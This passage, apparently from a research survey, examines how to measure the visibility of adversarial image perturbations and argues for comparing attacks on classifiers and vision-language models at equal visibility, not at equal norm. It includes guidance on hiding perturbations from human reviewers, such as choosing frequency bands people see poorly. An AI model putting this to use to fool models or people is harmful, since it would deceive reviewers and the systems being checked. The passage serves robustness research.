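Laidlaw and colleagues tested these two attacks and five others by showing online workers the original and the attacked image for one second each, in random order, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. The workers then said whether the images were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and called 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different. The next table shows the share of attacked pairs they called different, with the L2 limits converted to RMS changes for 224-pixel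 images.

| Attack and its two limits | Smaller limit | Larger limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| L-infinity, 4/255 and 8/255 | 11% | 39% |
| L2, RMS change of 3.1 and 6.2 | 12% | 51% |
| Recolouring, 0.06 and 0.12 | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, LPIPS of 0.5 and 1 | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, LPIPS of 0.5 and 1 | 27% | 45% |

With AlexNet features, the average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. L2 and SSIM did worse. But the correlation is based on only 21 averages, with each attack included at three strengths. Almost any distance grows when an attack becomes stronger, which raises the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph.

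The last two rows show the weakness of LPIPS as a budget. Both attacks had a limit of 0.5, but people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD. PPGD may have used less of its budget, but the shared limit still did not make the two attacks equally visible.

Recolouring changes colours with a smooth function instead of adding grain. People noticed it far more often than the other attacks at the smaller limit, but its strength was not matched to theirs, so we can conclude little about frequency from this result.

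### Training against LPIPS-bounded attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of LPA to make the training images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best PAT classifier stayed correct on 32.5 per cent of images under all five attacks that don't use LPIPS: L2, L-infinity, JPEG-based, recolouring, and one that shifts pixels sideways. It had not trained on any of these attacks. Training against L2 attacks gave 12.3 per cent, and training against L-infinity attacks gave 0.5 per cent.

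This broader robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images, 72.6 per cent compared with 89.1 per cent for ordinary training. The PAT classifier was also somewhat worse against L2 and L-infinity attacks than classifiers trained specifically for them. LPA at a bound of 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 2.4 per cent, so it was far from robust to perceptual attacks of that size.

LPIPS seems useful for limiting many kinds of change with one budget. The experiments don't show that the resulting classifier resists smooth and grainy perturbations equally well at equal visibility, because none of the attacks isolates a frequency band.

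### Optimising against a learned distance

The main objection is that an attacker can exploit the distance as well as the classifier. Muthukumar (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, points out that all neural perceptual distances are open to adversarial attack. Under the formula for the PPGD step, if the LPIPS network is a tenth as sensitive to one pattern as to another, and both patterns have the same gradient, the attack puts 100 times as much amplitude into the first. If people see that pattern well, the image will look bad despite its good score.

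LPIPS is most sensitive at a different frequency than people are, so an attack might well favour a band where people are more sensitive than the network. This is an inference from the formula and the contrast tests, and measuring the spectrum of LPA perturbations could test it.

Much of the published evidence concerns nearly invisible changes that produce a large perceptual distance. *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that a small L-infinity perturbation can do this to LPIPS. This makes LPIPS unreliable, but an attacker working within an LPIPS budget needs the opposite error, a visible change that produces a small distance. The difference between LPA and PPGD is more relevant evidence of that error.

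Some learned distances are designed to resist adversarial attacks. *R-LPIPS* replaces the ordinary LPIPS features with ones from adversarial training, and attacks built on this new distance also broke the earlier PAT defence. LipSim, a later distance, comes with a robustness guarantee against L2 perturbations. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that R-LPIPS and LipSim lose a lot of accuracy in matching human judgements on clean images. It instead uses adversarial training to make the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, robust. After further training on human comparisons, the resulting distance performs about as well as DreamSim, a leading learned distance, and is also robust.

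A robust distance limits how far a small extra perturbation can lower the score of a visibly altered image. But if a distance gives some patterns, such as smooth colour patches, too low a score even without optimisation, it can still do so after robust training. A robust distance therefore needs its own contrast tests before anyone uses it to compare frequencies.

Muthukumar proposes Projected Displacement, a measure meant to distinguish safe perturbations, which preserve an image's true label, from unsafe ones, which change it. It does not use a neural network, so an attacker has one less target. But it does not measure visibility, since a large coloured patch can be obvious without changing the true label.

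An attack optimised for one distance can also be evaluated with another. *DASH* combines ten existing attacks, weighting them to lower the classifier's confidence and keep SSIM high, and also reports LPIPS. Against one defended CIFAR-100 model, it succeeded on 99.77 per cent of images with an average SSIM of 0.944. AdvAD, an earlier attack designed for perceptual quality, succeeded on 79.14 per cent with an average SSIM of 0.832.

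The second distance has to differ enough from the first. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, made adversarial examples against LPIPS that also misled other similarity measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine measures because they can disagree on adversarial images and attackers can target each of them. But some of the nine are closely related. LPIPS and DISTS both use features from convolutional networks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between LPIPS and a model of human contrast sensitivity.

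Perturbations with similar SSIM scores can differ in LPIPS and in how visible they are. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack on software that detects AI-generated images, using the same budget for each. Both have an SSIM of around 0.96, but LPIPS is about 0.24 for the first version and 0.38 for the second, which the paper describes as more apparent.

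### The normalised disturbance visibility index

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, address a different problem with the L2 norm. They noticed that changes concentrated in patches were easier to see than scattered changes with the same norm. Their normalised disturbance visibility (NDV) index divides the L2 norm by the number of values that changed:

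$$\mathrm{NDV}=1000\,\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_0+c} ,$$

where ‖δ‖₀ counts the changed values and c is a small constant. Lower scores are supposed to mean less visible perturbations.

There is little evidence for the index. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues ran no test with observers. They show three photographs, each attacked by both their own method and Square attack, with perturbations of nearly equal L2 norm. Square attack left more obvious colour artefacts and had the higher NDV.

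The scores reported for ImageNet imply that Square attack changed about 59 per cent of the values and the other five attacks changed nearly all. For those five, NDV is the L2 norm divided by a constant. NDV gives the two chessboards the same score, so it can't help compare smooth and grainy perturbations that cover the whole image.

An attacker can also lower the NDV by changing more of the image. For example, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 10 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale that affects 10,000 values of a 224×224 colour image has an NDV of 1. Changing all the remaining values by one grey level raises the norm to 10.1 but lowers the NDV 15-fold, to 0.067, even though the original perturbation is just as visible.

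Image size also distorts the NDV. At a fixed RMS change, doubling the width and height of the image doubles the L2 norm but quadruples the divisor, which halves the NDV. Reporting the RMS change together with the share of values that changed would show more clearly how concentrated a perturbation is.

### Calibration against harmless edits

A raw LPIPS score means little to most readers, so some papers compare it with the score of an ordinary edit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on models that answer questions about images. The attacks have a budget of 8/255 and change how confident the model appears without changing its answer. The ordinary edits are saving the image as a nearly lossless JPEG at quality 95, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it.

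| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---:|---:|
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS distance is about 11 times that of the JPEG copy and slightly less than that of the crop. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the attack as comparable to a minor harmless edit, but note that close inspection reveals it in a minority of images. They don't claim that it is invisible, and these measurements would not support that claim.

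The crop is a poor guide to how visible added noise is. It moves edges by a pixel or two, which changes many pixel values and network features, but few people would notice it. An attack with the same LPIPS can put grain or colour patches in a clear sky. SSIM scores the crop much worse than the attack, mostly because SSIM is very sensitive to small shifts. People often noticed the attack in the detection studies at the same budget of 8/255 and in the table of same-or-different answers above.

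Like an adversarial attack, JPEG compression adds errors to the picture, but it can be a misleading reference for LPIPS at stronger settings. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* found that JPEG had lower LPIPS than the other distortions tested, despite significant artefacts. An attack with the same LPIPS as a heavily compressed photograph could therefore be more or less visible than the compression.

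Averages also don't show the worst cases. The attack's mean LPIPS ranged from 0.051 to 0.080 across models and datasets, but one image reached 0.385. If a person reviews every image, a few obvious failures may matter more than the mean.

Harmless edits still help show whether a perturbation's score is small or large. They would be more informative if they resembled the perturbation, with mild camera noise used for a grainy attack and a slight uneven tint for a smooth one. Observers would have to judge both the edits and the attack, because the edits can calibrate the score only if their visibility is known.

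### Choosing a distance

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the energy of different frequency bands | RMS change in the finished image | Doesn't predict visibility |
| Predicting which faint patterns people can see | ColorVideoVDP or DCT thresholds | Needs the display and viewing distance |
| Catching smooth brightness changes when the display is unknown | MS-SSIM | Can miss changes in colour |
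| Measuring the size of colour shifts | CIEDE2000 | Ignores how the shifts are arranged |
| Judging how well texture hides a perturbation | LPIPS | Unreliable if the attack optimised it |
| Training against many kinds of change | LPIPS budget | Needs strong attacks and a second distance for testing |
| Claiming that people can't see a perturbation | Tests with observers | The result depends on the task and viewing conditions |

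## Comparing attacks at equal visibility instead of equal norm

Guo and colleagues' low-frequency boundary attack needed a median of 1,128 queries per image, compared with 4,020 for the unrestricted version. The count for each image stops once the RMS change falls to about 8 grey levels. If a smooth perturbation of that size is easier to see than a grainy one, the low-frequency attack needs fewer queries partly because it stops at a more visible perturbation.

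That comparison holds the size limit fixed for each image and leaves out images on which an attack never reached the limit within 30,000 queries. Guo and colleagues also compared the attacks at an average L2 norm of 6.98 (about 4.6 grey levels RMS) across 1,000 images. The low-frequency attack needed 2,926 queries on average and the unrestricted one 14,217, nearly five times as many. This second comparison matches only the average size, so the two attacks' perturbations of a given image may differ in size, and neither comparison holds visibility fixed.

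Part of the saving may come from differences between the attacks other than frequency. The unrestricted attack queries the model twice in each round, once after adding random noise and once after moving towards the original. The low-frequency attack uses a large, fixed noise step and queries only once. The median number of rounds is 2,010 for the unrestricted attack and 1,128 for the low-frequency attack, so the saving is 1.8-fold in rounds instead of 3.6-fold in queries. The fixed step may not suit the unrestricted attack, so the saving due to frequency could lie between these figures.

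NES, the other query-based attack in the paper, gives a cleaner comparison because its low-frequency and unrestricted versions finished at almost the same average L2 norm. NES estimates the gradient from the model's scores on many slightly altered copies of the image. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, the low-frequency version needed a median of 12,444 queries and the unrestricted version needed 22,389, again 1.8 times as many.

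Reducing a perturbation's size takes more queries. If the smooth perturbation has to be smaller than the grainy one to be equally visible, the low-frequency attack must keep running after it reaches the shared norm limit, which reduces its advantage in query count.

One of Guo and colleagues' results should still hold after adjusting for visibility. Against models that compress or simplify the image first, the unrestricted attack made no progress, while the low-frequency attack reduced its perturbation to about 8 grey levels RMS. The smooth perturbation may well be visible at that size, but the unrestricted attack didn't find a less visible one.

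### Measuring queries at a chosen visibility

A comparison at equal visibility starts with perturbations of several sizes from each attack. An attack that gradually shrinks its perturbation can produce them all in one run if the experimenter saves the best image after 500, 1,000, 2,000 queries and so on. An attack with a fixed perturbation budget needs a separate run for each size, for example 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

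The experimenter then rounds each saved image to whole grey levels and checks that the model still gets it wrong. Each image also gets a visibility score, preferably from human observers but otherwise from a model of human vision.

For image i and visibility limit v, let Q_i(v) be the number of queries after which the attack first has a misclassified image with a score of v or less. The success rate within q queries is the share of the N images that meet the limit in time:

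$$S(v,q)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : Q_i(v)\le q\,\} .$$

Plotting S against v for a fixed number of queries shows which attack is stronger at each level of visibility. Plotting the median of Q_i(v) against v shows how many queries an attack typically needs at each level. Both plots should count images that never meet the limit as failures, because leaving them out biases the comparison toward whichever attack fails more often. The median still exists as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

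The experimenter should draw separate curves for photographs with large smooth areas and photographs with texture nearly everywhere, because the ranking of the attacks may differ between them. Fine texture hides high-frequency grain better than it hides smooth low-frequency patches, so a low-frequency attack may lose more of its advantage on textured photographs than on smooth ones. A second visibility score with different biases is also worth adding. If the two scores give different rankings, the paper should report both.

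Most query-based attacks try to minimise the L2 norm, so scoring their images for visibility afterwards understates how well they could hide their perturbations. An attacker who cared about visibility would use the visibility score to decide which steps to accept. The fairest test therefore has both attacks minimise the same visibility score, then evaluates the results with a different score or, preferably, with human observers.

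### When a fourfold saving survives

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that at an RMS change of 8, an unrestricted attack needs 4,000 queries and a low-frequency attack needs 1,000. Suppose also that for both attacks, the number of queries grows as the size s shrinks, in proportion to 1/s^p with p = 1.5. If the smooth perturbation must be k times smaller to look the same as the grainy one, the saving at equal visibility is

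$$\frac{4}{k^{\,p}} .$$

| Smooth perturbation that looks like grain with an RMS change of 8 | k | Queries for the low-frequency attack | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RMS change of 12 | 0.67 | 540 | 7.3-fold |
| RMS change of 8 | 1 | 1,000 | 4-fold |
| RMS change of 5.3 | 1.5 | 1,840 | 2.2-fold |
| RMS change of 3.2 | 2.5 | 3,950 | None |
| RMS change of 2 | 4 | 8,000 | Needs twice as many |

The saving grows if smooth perturbations are harder to see, and it disappears when k reaches about 2.5, which is realistic for some attacks. For attacks at 16/255 with a cutoff of 128, viewed on plain grey at 60 cm, the earlier threshold estimates suggest a k of about 2.4. For much lower cutoffs, the versions of the formula give results that differ too much to be useful.

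The exponent p matters as much as k. The saving would disappear at k = 4 if p were 1, but at k = 2 if p were 2.

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) reports results that allow a similar calculation for a real attack. The attack uses only the model's answers. It starts from an image at the point where the answer changes, adds many small random patterns, and uses the answers to estimate which direction leads most directly to a wrong answer. It then searches for a better image along a semicircle between the original and the current image. No point on the semicircle is further from the original than the current image, so the perturbation can't grow.

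Reza and colleagues drew the random patterns from the lowest DCT frequencies and tried five frequency cutoffs on 100 images. The next table gives the median perturbation sizes for two of those cutoffs, converted to RMS grey levels. Any wrong answer counted as a success.

| Queries | RMS change, cutoff at 3/4 of image width | RMS change, cutoff at 1/8 of image width | Ratio of sizes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
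| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 2,500 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The last column gives the break-even value of k. After 1,000 queries, the smoother attack is ahead unless its perturbation has to be more than 2.2 times smaller than the other attack's to be equally visible. After 10,000 queries, a difference of about 13 per cent would cancel its lead. This ratio is easy to calculate from most published results and is more useful for comparing attacks at equal visibility than a query count at one norm.

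The results also give rough values for p. With the lower cutoff, p was about 1.3 between 1,000 and 2,500 queries, 1.4 between 2,500 and 5,000, and 2.2 between 5,000 and 10,000. Each further reduction in size therefore takes the smooth attack more queries than the last, so a strict visibility limit puts it at a greater disadvantage than a loose one.

Another attack in the same test, SurFree, gained almost nothing from low frequencies. After 1,000 queries, it reached 5.9 grey levels with the higher cutoff and 6.1 with the lower one. Even a small visibility penalty for low frequencies would put the lower-cutoff version further behind. The benefit of low frequencies depends on how an attack searches, so Guo and colleagues' savings may not carry over to other attacks.

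By 10,000 queries, visibility hardly matters in this test, because few people would notice an RMS change below 1 in either band. Perturbations this small may also be lost when the image is saved. At an RMS change of 0.7, if the pixel changes follow a bell curve, about half of them are smaller than half a grey level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would remove them. Equal visibility matters more when the attacker has few queries, faces a defended model or needs a particular wrong answer, because those attacks need larger perturbations.

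### Model vulnerability by frequency band

White-box attacks don't need queries, so they are compared by success rate. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tested such attacks on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B, using 400 questions and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks succeeded 79.0 per cent of the time when restricted to low frequencies, 82.25 per cent when restricted to high frequencies and 81.25 per cent without a frequency restriction.

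All three attacks changed about 95 per cent of the model's answers. The standard error of each rate is about 2 percentage points, so the rates are practically the same. The paper presents this as evidence that such models don't rely mainly on low frequencies, and the result is consistent with that reading. But when the rates are this close to 100 per cent, tests at a budget of 8/255 can't show which frequency band does more damage per unit of perturbation size. Runs at 1/255 or 2/255 would be more informative.

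The study did not measure visibility. If the two bands are equally effective at this budget, an attacker who wants to stay hidden should choose the one people see less well. For a large picture at normal viewing distance, that is probably the high band.

More generally, suppose that an RMS change of 1 in band b has an effect m_b on the model and is h_b times the human visibility threshold. For small perturbations, the effect at threshold is roughly

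$$\frac{m_b}{h_b} .$$

A comparison at equal norm measures only m_b, but the best bands for a hidden attack are those where the model is sensitive and people aren't. If a model's sensitivity varied across bands in exactly the same way as human sensitivity, m_b would be highest where people see best. The ratio would still be the same in every band, so no band would hide an attack better than any other.

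An experiment on multimodal models by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues provides some evidence about m_b. The researchers showed each model noise from one frequency band at increasing contrast and asked, in 25 different wordings, whether the image contained a pattern. They took the contrast at which half the answers were yes as the model's threshold. The correlation between the resulting sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 to 0.86 across eight models.

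They then measured how well the models classified photographs with the matched noise described earlier. For the two models whose results they show, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, accuracy fell most when the noise was near the frequencies the model was most sensitive to. A model's contrast sensitivity curve may therefore be an easy way to predict which frequencies it is vulnerable to.

Most of the models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. If that also held for adversarial perturbations, low frequencies would be a poor choice at equal visibility, even where they worked well at equal norm. The evidence is limited, though, because an optimised perturbation can exploit weaknesses that random noise rarely hits, and because the models' answers depended on the wording of the question.

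### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, come close to the procedure described above. They plot success rates after 3,000 queries against limits on SSIM and LPIPS, and success rates at fixed limits against the number of queries.

The LGC attack uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. LGC changes the code, rebuilds the image from both the old and the new code, and adds the difference between the two rebuilt images to the original photograph. Errors that the autoencoder makes in both rebuilt images largely cancel out. LGC searches along the same semicircles as CGBA.

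In attacks that had to make a ResNet-50 classifier give a particular wrong answer, LGC had an average SSIM of 0.960 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.326 for CGBA. Khine and colleagues attribute CGBA's low score to changing pixels directly, which they say adds unnatural high-frequency artefacts. However, they ran CGBA with its usual low-frequency sampling, at a cutoff of one quarter of the image width, so the result does not compare a low-frequency attack with a high-frequency one.

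The sizes are not comparable either. The RMS change was about 8.4 grey levels for LGC and 51 for CGBA, so CGBA's perturbation had 37 times the energy. Attacks like CGBA start from a photograph of the wrong class and work back towards the original. Reza and colleagues report that the perturbation in their first usable image typically has an L2 norm of around 85. CGBA's norm was still 78 after 10,000 queries, so its images probably looked more like a blend of two photographs than like one photograph with noise.

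CGBA also did much worse in this test than in its own paper. Its median L2 norm at this point was 74.1 in the new test and 17.3 in the original, although both papers give the same main settings. HSJA, an older attack that samples all frequencies, had nearly the same median in both papers, 18.2 and 17.7. Something other than the choice of test images probably went wrong for CGBA, so the gap between 0.960 and 0.326 is weak evidence of how visible either kind of perturbation is.

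HSJA is a better baseline. After 10,000 queries, it had an average RMS change of 14.2 and an SSIM of 0.726. LGC had a slightly larger RMS change of 16.0 after 5,000 queries, but its SSIM was 0.906. LGC also had the better LPIPS, at 0.144 compared with 0.290. The visibility of a perturbation therefore seems to depend on its shape as well as its size.

The same tables allow a comparison at similar sizes when any wrong answer counts as success. These averages are for a vision transformer, another type of image classifier.

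| Attack | Queries | RMS change | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HSJA, all frequencies | 2,500 | 8.5 | 0.778 | 0.214 |
| CGBA, low frequencies | 1,000 | 8.7 | 0.827 | 0.225 |
| LGC | 1,000 | 7.3 | 0.956 | 0.079 |

At equal L2 norm, CGBA looks better than HSJA by SSIM and slightly worse by LPIPS. Interpolation between the reported results suggests that HSJA would need about 2,400 queries to match the L2 norm or LPIPS that CGBA reaches after 1,000, and about 3,500 to match its SSIM. The larger saving by SSIM is expected, because SSIM's formula penalises smooth changes less. The two attacks also search differently, so frequency explains only part of the saving.

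After 10,000 queries on the same classifier, the norm and SSIM rank the attacks in opposite orders. CGBA had the smaller RMS change (1.1, against 2.0 for LGC), but LGC had the higher SSIM (0.996, against 0.993). Khine and colleagues describe an SSIM of 0.992, from a variant of CGBA, as noticeable degradation. That variant's change of about 1.2 grey levels seems unlikely to be noticeable, and they did not ask observers whether they could see it.

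The visibility limits in their plots also need care. For attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, an image passes if its SSIM is at least 0.75. The wave with 14 cycles per image and an RMS change of 8 in the earlier SSIM table would pass even on plain grey, where people should see it easily. For attacks that accept any wrong answer, they use more reasonable limits of 0.99 for SSIM and 0.05 for LPIPS. However, SSIM can miss smooth patches of colour, and perturbations from an autoencoder may well be smooth because autoencoders tend to lose fine detail.

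### Changes that exceed the norm but pass unnoticed

A norm budget can also make attacks look weaker than they are, because it excludes changes that people would accept as normal. Suppose an attacker makes a photograph slightly warmer by raising every red value by 12 and lowering every blue value by 12. The change has an L-infinity norm of 12/255 and an RMS of 9.8/255, so it exceeds a limit of 8/255, but someone who never saw the original might not notice it. Brightening a picture by 10 per cent raises a pixel value of 200 to 220, and that change of 20 exceeds even a limit of 16/255.

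A uniform tint gives an attacker only a few numbers to choose, so it will often fail to fool a model. Smoothly varying tints offer more choices. A norm-limited test excludes them once they exceed the limit, even if they fool the model every time.

Good evidence shows that unremarkable changes outside a norm budget can affect models, although it comes from shifting images rather than recolouring them. *Same Answer, Different Representations* moved images sideways or vertically, which hardly alters their appearance but can change individual pixel values greatly. A single shift changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer 6.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of the tested shifts changed it for 16.8 per cent of the images. An attacker could try several shifts and keep one that works.

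A procedure based on visibility can include large smooth changes, but its score must fit the viewer's task. If the score is based on differences from the original, the procedure will reject many tints that nobody would question when seeing the altered image alone.

### Whether attackers need to be invisible

Comparing attacks at equal visibility matters only if the attacker needs to keep people from noticing the perturbation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the usual small-perturbation rules do not reflect real security concerns, and that researchers should explain what motivates their rules. It defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a particular original, and describes different rules for different security settings.

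The objection is strong for many attacks. Someone who uploads a banned picture wants other people to recognise its content, but doesn't need the picture to match an earlier version. If only software checks the upload, visible colour patches don't hinder the attacker. A low-frequency attack then keeps its full advantage in query count, and comparing attacks at equal visibility would understate the danger.

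Attackers whose images go to a human reviewer need to limit how visible their changes are, as do photographers who alter portraits to stop face recognition. For them, comparing attacks by query count at equal norm can be seriously misleading.

One reply to the objection is that a fixed bound is useful as a controlled test even if no attacker obeys it. Anyone can calculate a norm exactly, without a display or a group of observers, and results from different years remain comparable. Proofs of robustness also need a precisely defined set of perturbations. A model that fails on tiny changes has a fault worth studying, whatever attackers do.

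Using equal norms is a good way to compare two classifiers under the same attack, because the perturbations are likely to be similarly visible for both. It is much weaker for comparing two attacks on one classifier, because the perturbations may differ systematically in frequency, and therefore in visibility, even when their norms are equal.

### Conventions in benchmarks and query attacks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, began with L-infinity perturbations, L2 perturbations and common corruptions because these were the most studied settings. Its original L-infinity leaderboard for CIFAR-10 used a limit of 8/255. Common corruptions include smooth changes such as fog and grainy ones such as noise, but no attacker optimises them. In none of these settings are perturbations compared at equal visibility or results reported by frequency band.

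Comparisons at equal visibility would not be hard to add to existing benchmarks. RobustBench invites better attacks and adaptive tests that complement its standard ones, so researchers could submit a low-frequency attack that stays within the existing limits. Some benchmarks already plot accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. They could score the same images for visibility and plot accuracy against that score without running new attacks.

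Low-frequency sampling remains common in query-based attacks. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, draw their random patterns from low DCT frequencies to estimate gradients from a model's scores. Their stated goal is an imperceptible adversarial example, but their attack minimises the L2 norm. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the frequency statistics of the clean image to choose a starting direction without any queries. Because photographs usually have most of their energy at low frequencies, this direction may well be smooth too.

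When two attacks both sample low frequencies, their perturbations may be about equally visible at equal norm, which would make the norm a reasonable basis for comparison. Comparing at equal norm is most misleading when a paper tests a new low-frequency attack against an older one that uses every frequency. Low-frequency attacks also differ in their frequency cutoffs, which ranged from about one fifth to one half of the image width among the attacks that used DCT sampling in the main CGBA tests.

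The norm limit for success also varies. The CGBA paper counts an attack as successful below an L2 norm of 2.5 if any wrong answer will do, and below 12 if it must produce a particular one. These limits correspond to RMS changes of 1.6 and 7.9 grey levels. The smaller change is hard to see in most photographs, but the larger is often visible, so the two success rates are for attacks that differ in visibility.

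### What to report

A paper that compares attacks in different frequency bands should give:

- **Size:** the RMS change and the largest pixel change in the finished image, after rounding to whole grey levels and checking that the model still gets it wrong.
- **Frequency:** the cutoff in cycles per image, the share of energy inside the band, and the cutoff in cycles per degree for a stated screen and viewing distance.
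- **Query costs:** the number of queries per round, including any spent on choosing the cutoff or the starting image.
- **Results at several visibility limits:** success rates or median queries at each limit, with failed images included.
- **Visibility scores:** the main score and one with different biases, and whether either attack optimised them.
- **Break-even ratio:** the ratio of the two perturbation sizes at equal queries, next to the best available estimate of how much smaller the smooth one must be to look the same.
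- **Image types:** separate results for photographs with large smooth areas and photographs with texture nearly everywhere.
- **Baselines:** each older attack's results next to those in its original paper, with an explanation of any large gap.
- **The viewer:** whether the threat model includes a person who sees the original, a person who sees only the altered image, or nobody at all.
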